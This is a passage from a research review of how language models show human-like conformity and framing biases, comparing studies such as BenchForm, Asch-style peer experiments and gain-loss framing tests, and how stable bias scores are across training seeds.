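The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each kind of evidence, with 1 as the rational weight. In this task and in an investment task with 70% accuracy, the models gave too little weight to all the evidence. In a legal task with 55% accuracy, they gave other people's decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own evidence a weight of 0.81. The researchers call this "normative-like", but someone can trust others too much without wanting their approval. Only the legal task used accuracy this low, so the legal scenario could have caused the difference.

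*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models conform to win approval. Each of six models took part in an imaginary 20-person meeting to choose between two options, such as displaying a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a preference and told it that some of the others preferred the other option. Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five switched more often when the vote would count in a performance review. One of these five, GPT-5.1, switched at nearly the same rate in public and secret ballots, but much more often when the vote would count in the review.

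These changes gave the models no new evidence about the fruit, so informational influence doesn't easily explain the results. But a model could have learned from its training text that employees tend to vote with their colleagues when their vote affects their careers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this is not a true social norm, because the colleagues in the prompt have never been able to reward or punish the model. It suggests testing models in groups whose members can reward or punish them.

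*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) compared what models in groups stated publicly with the private beliefs that the researchers had given them. When the researchers removed an instruction to fit in, conformity fell by 14 percentage points on average but did not disappear, so the instruction can't explain the whole gap between public statements and private beliefs.

### The same answer from nobody

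Hu and Qu (2026) controlled for repetition in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read some inserted text and then answered again. The table shows how often the models changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
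| Six statements of a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same six statements from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same six statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models showed 57.4% conformity when the answers came from numbered people, but they changed their own answers more often when the answers were shown without the people. We therefore can't attribute the 57.4% to social influence, and a test with only the numbered people would not have shown this. Attributing the answers to an expert panel did add 12.9 points to the effect of the unattributed answers.

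Paraphrasing the six statements gave almost the same result (65.9%) as repeating them exactly. When the statements gave an option that did not exist, they changed only 15.2% of right answers. In a smaller test with two of the models, unattributed statements changed 97.0% of right answers, compared with 52.0% when the prompt described them as an unrelated random string. Treating the statements as evidence may explain much of the effect, but it can't justify changing about half of the right answers in response to text described as random.

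Even without peers, a model trained to please users might take "The answer is B" as the user's own opinion. This is less likely when the statements appear in a corrupted log file, but 67.7% of right answers still changed in that version. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that models followed peers less when the prompt assigned those peers to another group. A general habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern, which is another reason to doubt that training to please is the main cause.

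### BenchForm and its five protocols

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 difficult questions on reasoning and language. They tested 11 models under five protocols. In the first, the model answers alone. In the next two, it sees six other agents give either the right answer ("correct guidance") or the same wrong one ("wrong guidance"). In the last two, which add earlier rounds of discussion, the agents are right until the final round and then wrong ("trust"), or the reverse ("doubt").

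The next table gives the "conformity rate" of the largest model in each of five series, which is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly under the protocol.

| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
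| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The doubt protocol has the highest average, 47.2%, but "conformity" is a misleading name for what it measures. In its final round the other agents give the right answer, so a model that answers incorrectly is disagreeing with them. Psychologists use the term "anticonformity" for refusing to follow a group whether or not it is right. Averaging the three columns would combine opposite behaviours into one score.

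The trust protocol is also hard to interpret, because it makes sense to give some weight to agents who have been right before. For Llama 3 70B, the rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five, as expected if the model learned from their record. The wrong-guidance protocol is closest to Asch's experiment, but its score counts every wrong answer, including those that differ from the group's. Some answers might have changed without any peers, as about 10% did when Hu and Qu just asked their smaller models to double-check.

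### Conformity and receptivity

A model that ignores everyone will never follow a wrong majority, so a low conformity rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) therefore measures both how often 23 open models kept a right answer when four peers were wrong and how often they corrected a wrong answer when four peers were right.

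The models adopted the peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions that they had answered correctly alone. On a test of obscure facts that gave no answer options, the figure was 71.0%. The researchers tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity. The most effective one raised the share of right answers that the models kept on the general-knowledge test by 7.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

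Asking the models to reason step by step helped in subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer. The share of right answers they kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. Neither figure changed significantly in subjects that depended on recall. This fits the idea that the models were weighing evidence, because working out an answer gives them evidence that doesn't come from the peers.

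### From 0% to 83.3%

Soffer and colleagues (September 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. After seeing seven unanimous wrong answers, the models adopted the group's answer in 13.3% of cases. With step-by-step reasoning, this rate fell to 6.7%.

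They also assigned the model and its peers to groups, for example by telling the model that it belonged to Group Blue. Averaged over three kinds of group, conformity was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. In 1990, Abrams and colleagues found a much larger difference in people, with 58% for their own group and 8% for another. When the models used reasoning, the differences in their averages were no longer significant.

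*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model completed ten sentences 100 times by filling in a blank, as in "______ destruction of the rainforest". The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of words, and compared its choices before and after it read that other participants had all chosen the less popular word.

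With ten participants, the share of the model's answers giving their word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had often used that word itself. For words the model had never used, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's most common answer and by about 0 if it was far in meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the first effect to informational influence and say that words the model never used are closer to normative influence. But a near-synonym can be a good answer even if it didn't appear in 100 attempts. The results could simply show that models follow others when choosing between acceptable answers but not when the others' answer is wrong.

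In Bose's conformity experiment, five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer to a line or symbol problem. Without a persona or a label, each of the three models tested conformed in at most 0.9% of trials. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with symbols, while both Llama models stayed below 1%. Some of gpt-oss-120B's conforming responses contained the correct answer and then a statement that the model was following the group.

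Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently with an agreeable persona. With the experiment named, its conformity was 46.2% on the lines but only 3.8% on the symbols. This drop suggests the model had learned how people behave in Asch's experiment rather than how to respond to a group in general. For gpt-oss-120B, switching from lines to symbols reduced conformity only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so memory of the original materials can't explain most of its behaviour. It may still have been following the label or the persona's instruction to value group harmony.

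### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Opposing peers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, without a label or persona | Lines and symbols | 5 | 0% to 0.9% |
| Soffer and colleagues | Nine tasks, only questions solved alone | 7 | 13.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, wrong guidance | Hard questions on reasoning and language | 6 | 10.0% to 39.7% in the five models above |
| Hussain and Nielbo | General knowledge | 4 | 22.8% |
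| Hussain and Nielbo | Obscure facts | 4 | 71.0% |
| Hu and Qu, numbered people | Knowledge and reasoning | 6 | 57.4% |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Choice between words the model often uses | 10 | Rise of 49 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from how certain the model can be of the right answer. Bose's transcripts refer to a line of "15 units", which suggests that the prompts gave lengths as numbers, so the model only had to find two equal numbers. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs. When answering alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters got only 48% of these problems right, compared with 96% for models with at least 27 billion. Five of the 12 models exceeded Asch's conformity rate of 32% on this task, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A task that tests perception in people can therefore be trivial or hard for a model, depending on how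 the researcher writes it.

Testing only questions that a model got right doesn't ensure that it knew the answers. Suppose a model answers a share a of four-option questions correctly, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know. The share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is then

lucky share = (1 − a) / (3a)

On the hard science questions that Hussain and Nielbo used, the models averaged 36.9% accuracy, so as many as 57% of their right answers could have been guesses. Abandoning a guess when four others disagree is reasonable, so the researchers looked separately at answers that the models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. With four wrong peers, the models still changed 34.4% of these answers on the science test and 14.7% on the general-knowledge test, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

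The answer format and the choice of models matter too. Soffer and colleagues halved conformity by allowing the models to reason, whereas Hu and Qu read the answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters. Hu and Qu also used the smallest models and had the peers support each model's most plausible wrong answer. That last choice had only a modest effect, since even a randomly chosen wrong answer attributed to no one changed 60.7% of right answers. The 49-point figure measures something different, because it comes from questions on which the model lost little or nothing by agreeing.

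### The same pressures on people and models

If models share the human construct, conformity should respond to the same conditions in both. The next table compares four of them.

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | More conformity | More conformity |
| Larger majority | Full effect with three opponents | A large effect with one, and little further change after about five |
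| One ally with the right answer | Fall from 32% to 5.5% | No average change in one study, a moderate fall in another |
| A dissenter with a different wrong answer | Less conformity on some types of question | Little or no change |

Like people, models conform more when questions are harder. Across the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge test, Hussain and Nielbo found a strong negative correlation (−0.92) between the models' accuracy and their conformity. But, as with anchoring, a respondent that weighed evidence sensibly would show the same pattern.

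People and models differ more clearly in how they respond to the size of the majority. A single opponent hardly swayed Asch's participants, and the effect reached its full size with three. In models, one peer has nearly half the effect of a larger group. On the general-knowledge test, one peer reversed 11.2% of right answers and four reversed 22.8%. In the word test, one peer produced a shift of 22 points and ten produced a shift of 49. Repetition may explain part of this, because one unattributed statement changed most answers in Hu and Qu's smaller test. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that larger groups had more influence, but that an "expert" label mattered more than group size.

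The largest difference is in the effect of allies. In Soffer and colleagues' study, having one correct peer among seven barely changed average conformity, which was 14.1%, compared with 13.3% when none was correct. The following table shows how conformity changed as more peers gave the right answer.

| Correct peers | Models up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
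| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models mostly stopped giving the wrong answer once its supporters had lost their majority or were close to losing it, which looks like vote counting. The largest models changed more gradually. No group showed the sudden drop in conformity that one ally produces in people, although the largest models conformed so rarely that a large drop was hardly possible. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found that a correct dissenter reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3%, a reduction of about a third, compared with more than four-fifths in people.

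People also conform when the group is obviously wrong, which is why Asch's result was so surprising. The nearest equivalents for models are Bose's unlabelled tasks and the words far in meaning from the model's favourite, and both gave rates or shifts close to zero. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Asch's participants sat in a room with other people, while the models read a transcript. Researchers could improve it by giving people the same written prompts to read alone. If one ally then made little difference to people either, the setting would explain the contrast, rather than a difference between people and models.

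### What a conformity score can support

The evidence for claim 1, that the effect occurs in particular prompts, is overwhelming if "conformity" means only that answers move towards those attributed to peers. Claim 2, that the effect holds across wordings and content, is true for questions where the model is unsure or more than one answer is acceptable, but not for easy perceptual tasks without a label. Hussain and Nielbo used only one template for each condition, so their roughly one million answers provide little evidence about other wordings.

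Claim 3, a stable difference between models, has some unusually good support. Conformity ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models on the general-knowledge test, and the models ranked in almost the same order on the science test (rank correlation 0.97). The peers' wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, so a preference for one letter can't easily explain this. However, the correlations with the test of obscure facts were lower, at 0.74 and 0.65. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, which conformed least on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63.0% of its right answers on the obscure-facts test. The differences may also reflect knowledge, or a readiness to follow any statement in the prompt, rather than a social trait.

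The evidence does not support claim 4, that models have the same construct as people. Models respond to difficulty, public voting and group labels in the same direction as people, but they respond differently to majority size and allies, and unattributed answers can sway them more than answers from peers. The differences are stronger evidence than the similarities, which sound inference or learned scripts could produce without a shared construct.

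Claim 5, a forecast of how models behave in use, doesn't require a shared construct. But most of these tests used scripted peers and allowed the model only one reply, while real agents can question each other, check sources and revise their answers. A developer would need to compare the test scores with the errors the same models make when working in groups, and count how often those models accept a correction.

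## Framing

A framing experiment needs two descriptions of the same facts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
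|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose this | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Loss frame | "400 people will die": 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two sure options appear to have the same result. The two gambles also match. Yet the sure option was 50 percentage points more popular in the gain frame than in the loss frame. Physicians and university teachers showed the same reversal.

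Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. In 1999, Kühberger and colleagues combined more than 40 studies of similar problems and found that 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

### Three kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble. In attribute framing, they judge one thing by a single property, worded positively or negatively. For example, they might read that 85% of patients survive a treatment or that 15% die from it. In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it. A leaflet might say that using sunscreen keeps skin healthier, or that not using it can damage skin.

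Distinguishing these types of framing matters because their effects on people differ. Risky-choice framing has robust effects, and attribute framing seems to as well, but goal framing has very small effects, if any. The explanations also differ. Attitudes to risk can't explain why people prefer mince labelled "75% lean" to the same mince labelled "25% fat", since buying mince involves no gamble.

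Studies of language models often use "framing" for several different effects. Malberg and colleagues test attribute framing, whereas Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on choices between gambles. If a model scores high on one test and low on the other, the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Gains, losses and "at least 200"

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before. A formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 gives a gain of x a value of x^0.88. Leaving out the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the four options have these values:

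sure gain: 200^0.88 = 106

gamble on gains: 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93

sure loss: −(400^0.88) = −195

gamble on losses: −2/3 × 600^0.88 = −186

The sure option is better in the gain frame and the gamble is better in the loss frame. Prospect theory also gives losses more weight than gains, but this affects both options in the loss frame equally, so it can't change the choice.

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the two frames may not describe the same facts. Numbers in ordinary language often mean "at least". Someone told that they need £10 to enter a museum can still enter with £20. Someone who reads the disease problem this way will think that under the sure option at least 200 people are saved in the gain frame, but at least 400 die in the loss frame. It is then sensible to choose the sure option in the gain frame and reject it in the loss frame.

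One of Mandel's experiments used a scenario in which 600 people were at risk in a war zone. 64% of participants said they understood the number in the sure option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only the "at least" group showed a framing effect. When Mandel spelled out the missing part of each sure option, for example by adding that 400 people would not be saved, most participants read the number as exact and the framing effect disappeared.

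Other researchers tested the objection by adding only the word "exactly". When Mandel himself ran this test, the gap between the frames fell from 32 points to 16, but the groups were small and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated it with about 98 people in each group instead of 38, and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn got a similar result from 250 students over two years, with 63% choosing to save exactly 200 people and 25% choosing to let exactly 400 die.

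Adding "exactly" is a cleaner test than spelling out both outcomes. Spelling them out makes the number precise, but it also puts lives saved and lives lost in the same sentence, which disrupts both frames. The "at least" reading therefore probably contributes to the effect in some people but doesn't explain all of it.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can convey information. For example, people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer that the glass was probably full before.

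Both arguments apply to a language model at least as much as to a person, because the model learned what numbers and phrases mean from the way people write. If writers often use "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", a model that predicts text well should learn this. If doctors mention death rates mainly when they are worried, it should learn that too. Its choices could then shift with the frame even if it treats losses and gains the same way. To check, a researcher could ask the model how it interprets the number, and compare its choices with and without "exactly" before the number.

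### Twenty models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, avoided some of this ambiguity by using monetary gambles with stated probabilities. They gave the same three pairs of options to 20 models and 360 people in the United States.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33, 32.64 |
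| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000, 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 |

These amounts were winnings in the gain version and losses in the loss version. The researchers also changed the order of the options and sometimes replaced the probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. They asked the models to answer with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. These variations produced 324 different questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

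Ge and colleagues compared each pair of respondents by correlating how often they chose an option across all the questions. Among the best-known commercial models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) resembled each other closely and had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an imaginary agent that always picks the higher average payoff. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, formed another cluster and had correlations below 0.5 with that agent. Neither group closely resembled the human participants. The highest correlation any of these models had with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were less human-like than the conversational ones.

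The reasoning models' choices hardly depended on the order of the options or on whether the amounts were gains or losses. The conversational models' choices depended on both, and by the study's measure they were more sensitive to the frame than people were. That measure, called frame consistency, is the average over all questions of

consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of answers that choose a particular option. Suppose a model chooses the certain 3,500 in 80% of its answers about winnings and 30% of its answers about losses. Its consistency is 1 − |0.8 − 0.7| = 0.9. The next table applies the formula to some imaginary respondents.

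| Respondent | Chooses certain win | Chooses certain loss | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average payoff | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Follows the usual human pattern | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Someone who takes the certain win but gambles to avoid the certain loss, as people usually do, gets a perfect score. This is because the two versions describe different events, winning 3,500 and losing 3,500, so a respondent who wants more money should switch options between them. The measure shows whether respondents switch, not whether they would answer the two versions of the disease problem alike.

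The comparison with people has another weakness. Ge and colleagues pooled the 360 participants into one set of percentages. If half of them always chose the certain amount and half always gambled, every individual would score 0, but the pool would score 1. A model that habitually chooses the first option has a consistency of 0 however it treats gains and losses, and order strongly influenced the conversational models' choices. We therefore can't conclude that these models show a stronger version of the human framing effect.

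The result for reasoning models doesn't depend on this measure, because their choices closely match those of the payoff-maximising agent. But that agent would have no preference in the disease problem, where the sure option and the gamble each save 200 people on average. Skill at calculating payoffs may therefore not protect a model from framing effects in that problem.

When shown lists of past outcomes instead of probabilities, people made choices closer to those of the payoff-maximising agent, while the models' choices moved further away, especially those of the conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose more like the agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement.

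Ge and colleagues also compared related open models to find out what separates the two clusters. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The larger Qwen3-30B showed a similar contrast. They concluded that training for mathematical reasoning was the main cause. Six of the 20 models are intermediate stages in the training of the Olmo 3 family, so the sample is less varied than 20 separately trained models would be.

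### Letting models read more

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses problems much closer to the original. In each one, 600 people, hectares or other units are at risk. The sure option saves a third of them, and the gamble saves all or none. Every problem appeared in both a gain frame and a loss frame. Models either had to choose without any further information or could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards on subjects such as cost, reliability and the worst case.

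The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the sure option in the gain frame than in the loss frame.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

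Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern, four of them more strongly than Tversky and Kahneman's students. The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 cases. But for GPT-4o-mini it grew again with more cards, and with four it was larger than with none.

The cards did more than add information, so this result does not show that information removes the framing effect. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, which would push a model towards the sure option in the loss frame even if it remained just as sensitive to wording. Some cards described what would be kept and others what would be lost, so a model that opened both kinds saw both frames. The prompt also had a different format when cards were available. Chandramouli and Gernand point out all three problems and suggest a test with cards that favour neither option.

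Much of what remained of the effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one story, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of its answers to this story and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other story. Excluding this story, their gaps were 3 points or less. The models may have recognised the disease problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the stories, one model's gap without cards varied by as much as 50 points between versions.

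They also gave the original stories and cards to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When students opened no cards or one card, they chose the sure option 19 points more often in the gain stories. The difference was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither was clearly different from zero.

This resembles the models' results, but it doesn't show that reading reduces the framing effect in people. Every student saw the outbreak and a reserve fund described in terms of gains, then a storm and a wildfire in terms of losses, so differences between the frames could also come from the topics or their order. Students also opened fewer cards in the later stories, perhaps because they were tired, and those who read more may have differed in other ways from those who read less.

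### From "uncertain" to "no"

People who consult a chatbot tend to describe a plan and its chances and ask whether to go ahead. They rarely ask it to choose between a sure option and a gamble. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions of the first kind, about health, money, careers and legal rights. The prompts came in pairs that stated the same probability differently, for example as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Since each prompt describes one action by one probability, the test is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem.

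The answer changed between the gain and loss frames in 32.4% of the matched groups. It switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of groups, and the rest of the changes (98.1%) were to or from "uncertain". The two most common changes from the gain frame to the loss frame were "uncertain" to "no" and "yes" to "uncertain". Together they made up 92% of all changes, so the loss frame nearly always made the advice more negative. Counting only complete reversals would not have shown this.

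Random variation can't explain most of the effect. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 34.3% of the time across different frames, compared with 7.1% when the same prompt was repeated. Reasoning models also showed the effect. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed in 32.6% of the groups, although Ge and colleagues placed it among the frame-insensitive reasoning models.

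When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in the prompt, for example a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, the models' answers changed in only 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the same prompt was repeated. When they instead told the models to work out both probabilities themselves, the answers changed in 22.8% of cases. Spelling out both outcomes also removed the framing effect in Mandel's participants, so people and models respond to the same condition here. But any respondent that pays attention to what a prompt mentions would probably do so, whatever caused its framing effect.

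### When the prompt names the experiment

Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The table gives the gap between the frames as a proportion. Tversky and Kahneman's students would score 0.50 on this measure.

| Content | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented story | 0.019 | 0.787 |

Without the label, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames. With the label, it chose the sure option in the textbook problem 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% of the time for losses. Recall of the published percentages can't explain why the effect was larger in the invented story. A learned script could explain it if the model followed the script more freely where it had no published figures to match, but a single story of each kind is weak evidence.

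The disagreeable persona reversed the labelled effect, to −0.319 in the textbook problem and −0.456 in the invented story. If the label made the model act out the expected result, a disagreeable persona might well make it act out the opposite.

The unlabelled result seems to conflict with the large gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found in unlabelled prompts. The most likely reason is that they tested only models that answered directly, whereas gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models choose between gambles differently. The labelled result shows that a reasoning model can still produce the human pattern when the prompt suggests it.

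### The right direction for the wrong reasons

All these studies found some effects in the human direction, which could count as replications if direction were the only test. But the effects often differ in size from those in people. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 79 points is more than three times the average in Kühberger and colleagues' meta-analysis. The conditions that change the effect also differ. Naming the experiment produced the effect in gpt-oss-120B, and replacing probabilities with past outcomes moved people and models in opposite directions relative to the payoff-maximising agent. A single score in the human range would not show these differences.

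Researchers can also train copies of the same model in different ways, which psychologists can't do with people. If mathematical training makes one copy less sensitive to gain and loss framing, the training caused the change. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between mathematical skill and framing sensitivity. It still doesn't fully explain the original sensitivity, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. A reasoning model also writes out its working before it answers, so the reduced sensitivity may come from the extra steps as well as from what the model learned.

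The paired models are evidence about why models are susceptible to framing, but explaining why people are susceptible requires experiments on people. Numerical skill makes little difference to framing in people, so lessons in probability might not help them the way mathematical training seems to help models. Even if the lessons did help, that wouldn't show that the effect has the same cause in people and models.

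### Does unstable advice matter in itself?

Suppose two patients ask a chatbot about the same operation. One has read that it succeeds in 60% of cases and the other that it fails in 40%. If the chatbot tells the first that the decision is uncertain and advises the second against the operation, the difference could affect their health. The effect would be the same whether the model has a human-like bias, reads "60%" as "at least 60%", or has learned that people mention failure when they are worried.

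One could reply, following McKenzie and colleagues, that a patient who asks about the chance of failure may be more anxious about failing, and that a good adviser would take that into account. Either answer may also be acceptable when the reasons for and against an operation are equally good. But often the patient has copied the number from a leaflet, so the frame reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the leaflet. A clinic could then make a chatbot's advice more favourable by advertising its success rate instead of its failure rate.

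Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't enough to make advice good. A model that answered "no" to every question would never be affected by framing. Any adviser that must choose between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" will also face some cases near the boundaries, where a small shift in judgement changes the answer. Even so, a developer can measure the instability and reduce it by stating both probabilities, without first deciding what to call it.

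### How far the framing evidence goes

Claim 1, that there is an effect in particular prompts, is the most secure. Chandramouli and Gernand's no-card results and Zhang and colleagues' comparison with repeated answers both support it. Claim 2, that the effect holds across wordings and content, is well supported for advice, because Zhang and colleagues used 240 scenarios and got similar results with conversational wording. The support is weaker for risky choices, where the size of the effect varied greatly between paraphrases and Chandramouli and Gernand used only four topics.

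The evidence for claim 3, a stable difference between models, is mixed. Reasoning and conversational models differed consistently in how they chose between Ge and colleagues' gambles, but rankings of individual models by framing effect can change with the test setup. Of six models, Qwen3 235B had the second-largest gap without cards and the smallest with two cards. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32.6% against 22.8%), but it changed its advice less often (14.1% against 32.0%) with conversational prompts about a smaller set of scenarios.

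Claim 4, that models have the same construct as people, remains unsupported. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the human effect comes from attitudes to losses and how much from the way people read numbers, and the effect in models differs from the human one in size and in some of the conditions that influence it. The advice prompts are the most promising test of claim 5, a forecast of behaviour in use, because they resemble what users ask. But their scenarios are synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the scores with advice the models gave real users.

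## Whether bias scores are stable and predict behaviour

Someone who picks a model for its low bias scores assumes that the difference between models is stable (claim 3) and that it will affect how the chosen model behaves in use (claim 5). Researchers have tested stability only on a small scale, and they have hardly begun to test whether scores for anchoring, conformity and framing predict behaviour.

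### The same training with a different seed

Training a model involves chance. The software usually shuffles the training examples, for instance, in an order determined by a number called the seed. Itzhak and colleagues measured how much this matters in their experiment with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model three times on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, changing only the seed. The table gives the scores of the twelve resulting models for three of the 32 biases.

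| Pretrained model and instruction data | Anchoring | Conformity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 |
| T5, Flan | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |

The seed alone could change a conformity score from −0.02 to 0.27, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge never differed by more than 0.02 between seeds. A finished model keeps its tendencies, so its score can still be useful to someone who plans to use that model. But a developer who tunes a model once on new data and sees its anchoring score fall by 0.1 can't tell whether the data or the seed caused the drop.

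Framing separates the two pretrained models best. All six OLMo versions scored at least 0.32 and all six T5 versions at most 0.29, whereas the ranges for anchoring and conformity overlap. Even this gap may not last, because T5 scored higher (0.44) than OLMo (0.35) in the versions tuned by the models' original developers. Itzhak and colleagues used a tuning method that needs less compute and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which may explain the reversal. Across all the biases, the average scores of the three seeds correlated with those of the developers' version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

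### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues compared the effects of pretraining and instruction data by treating each model's 32 scores as a profile and measuring the distances between profiles. Two models with different pretraining were on average 12% farther apart than two with the same pretraining. The corresponding difference for instruction data was only 4%.

They also calculated a silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

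silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

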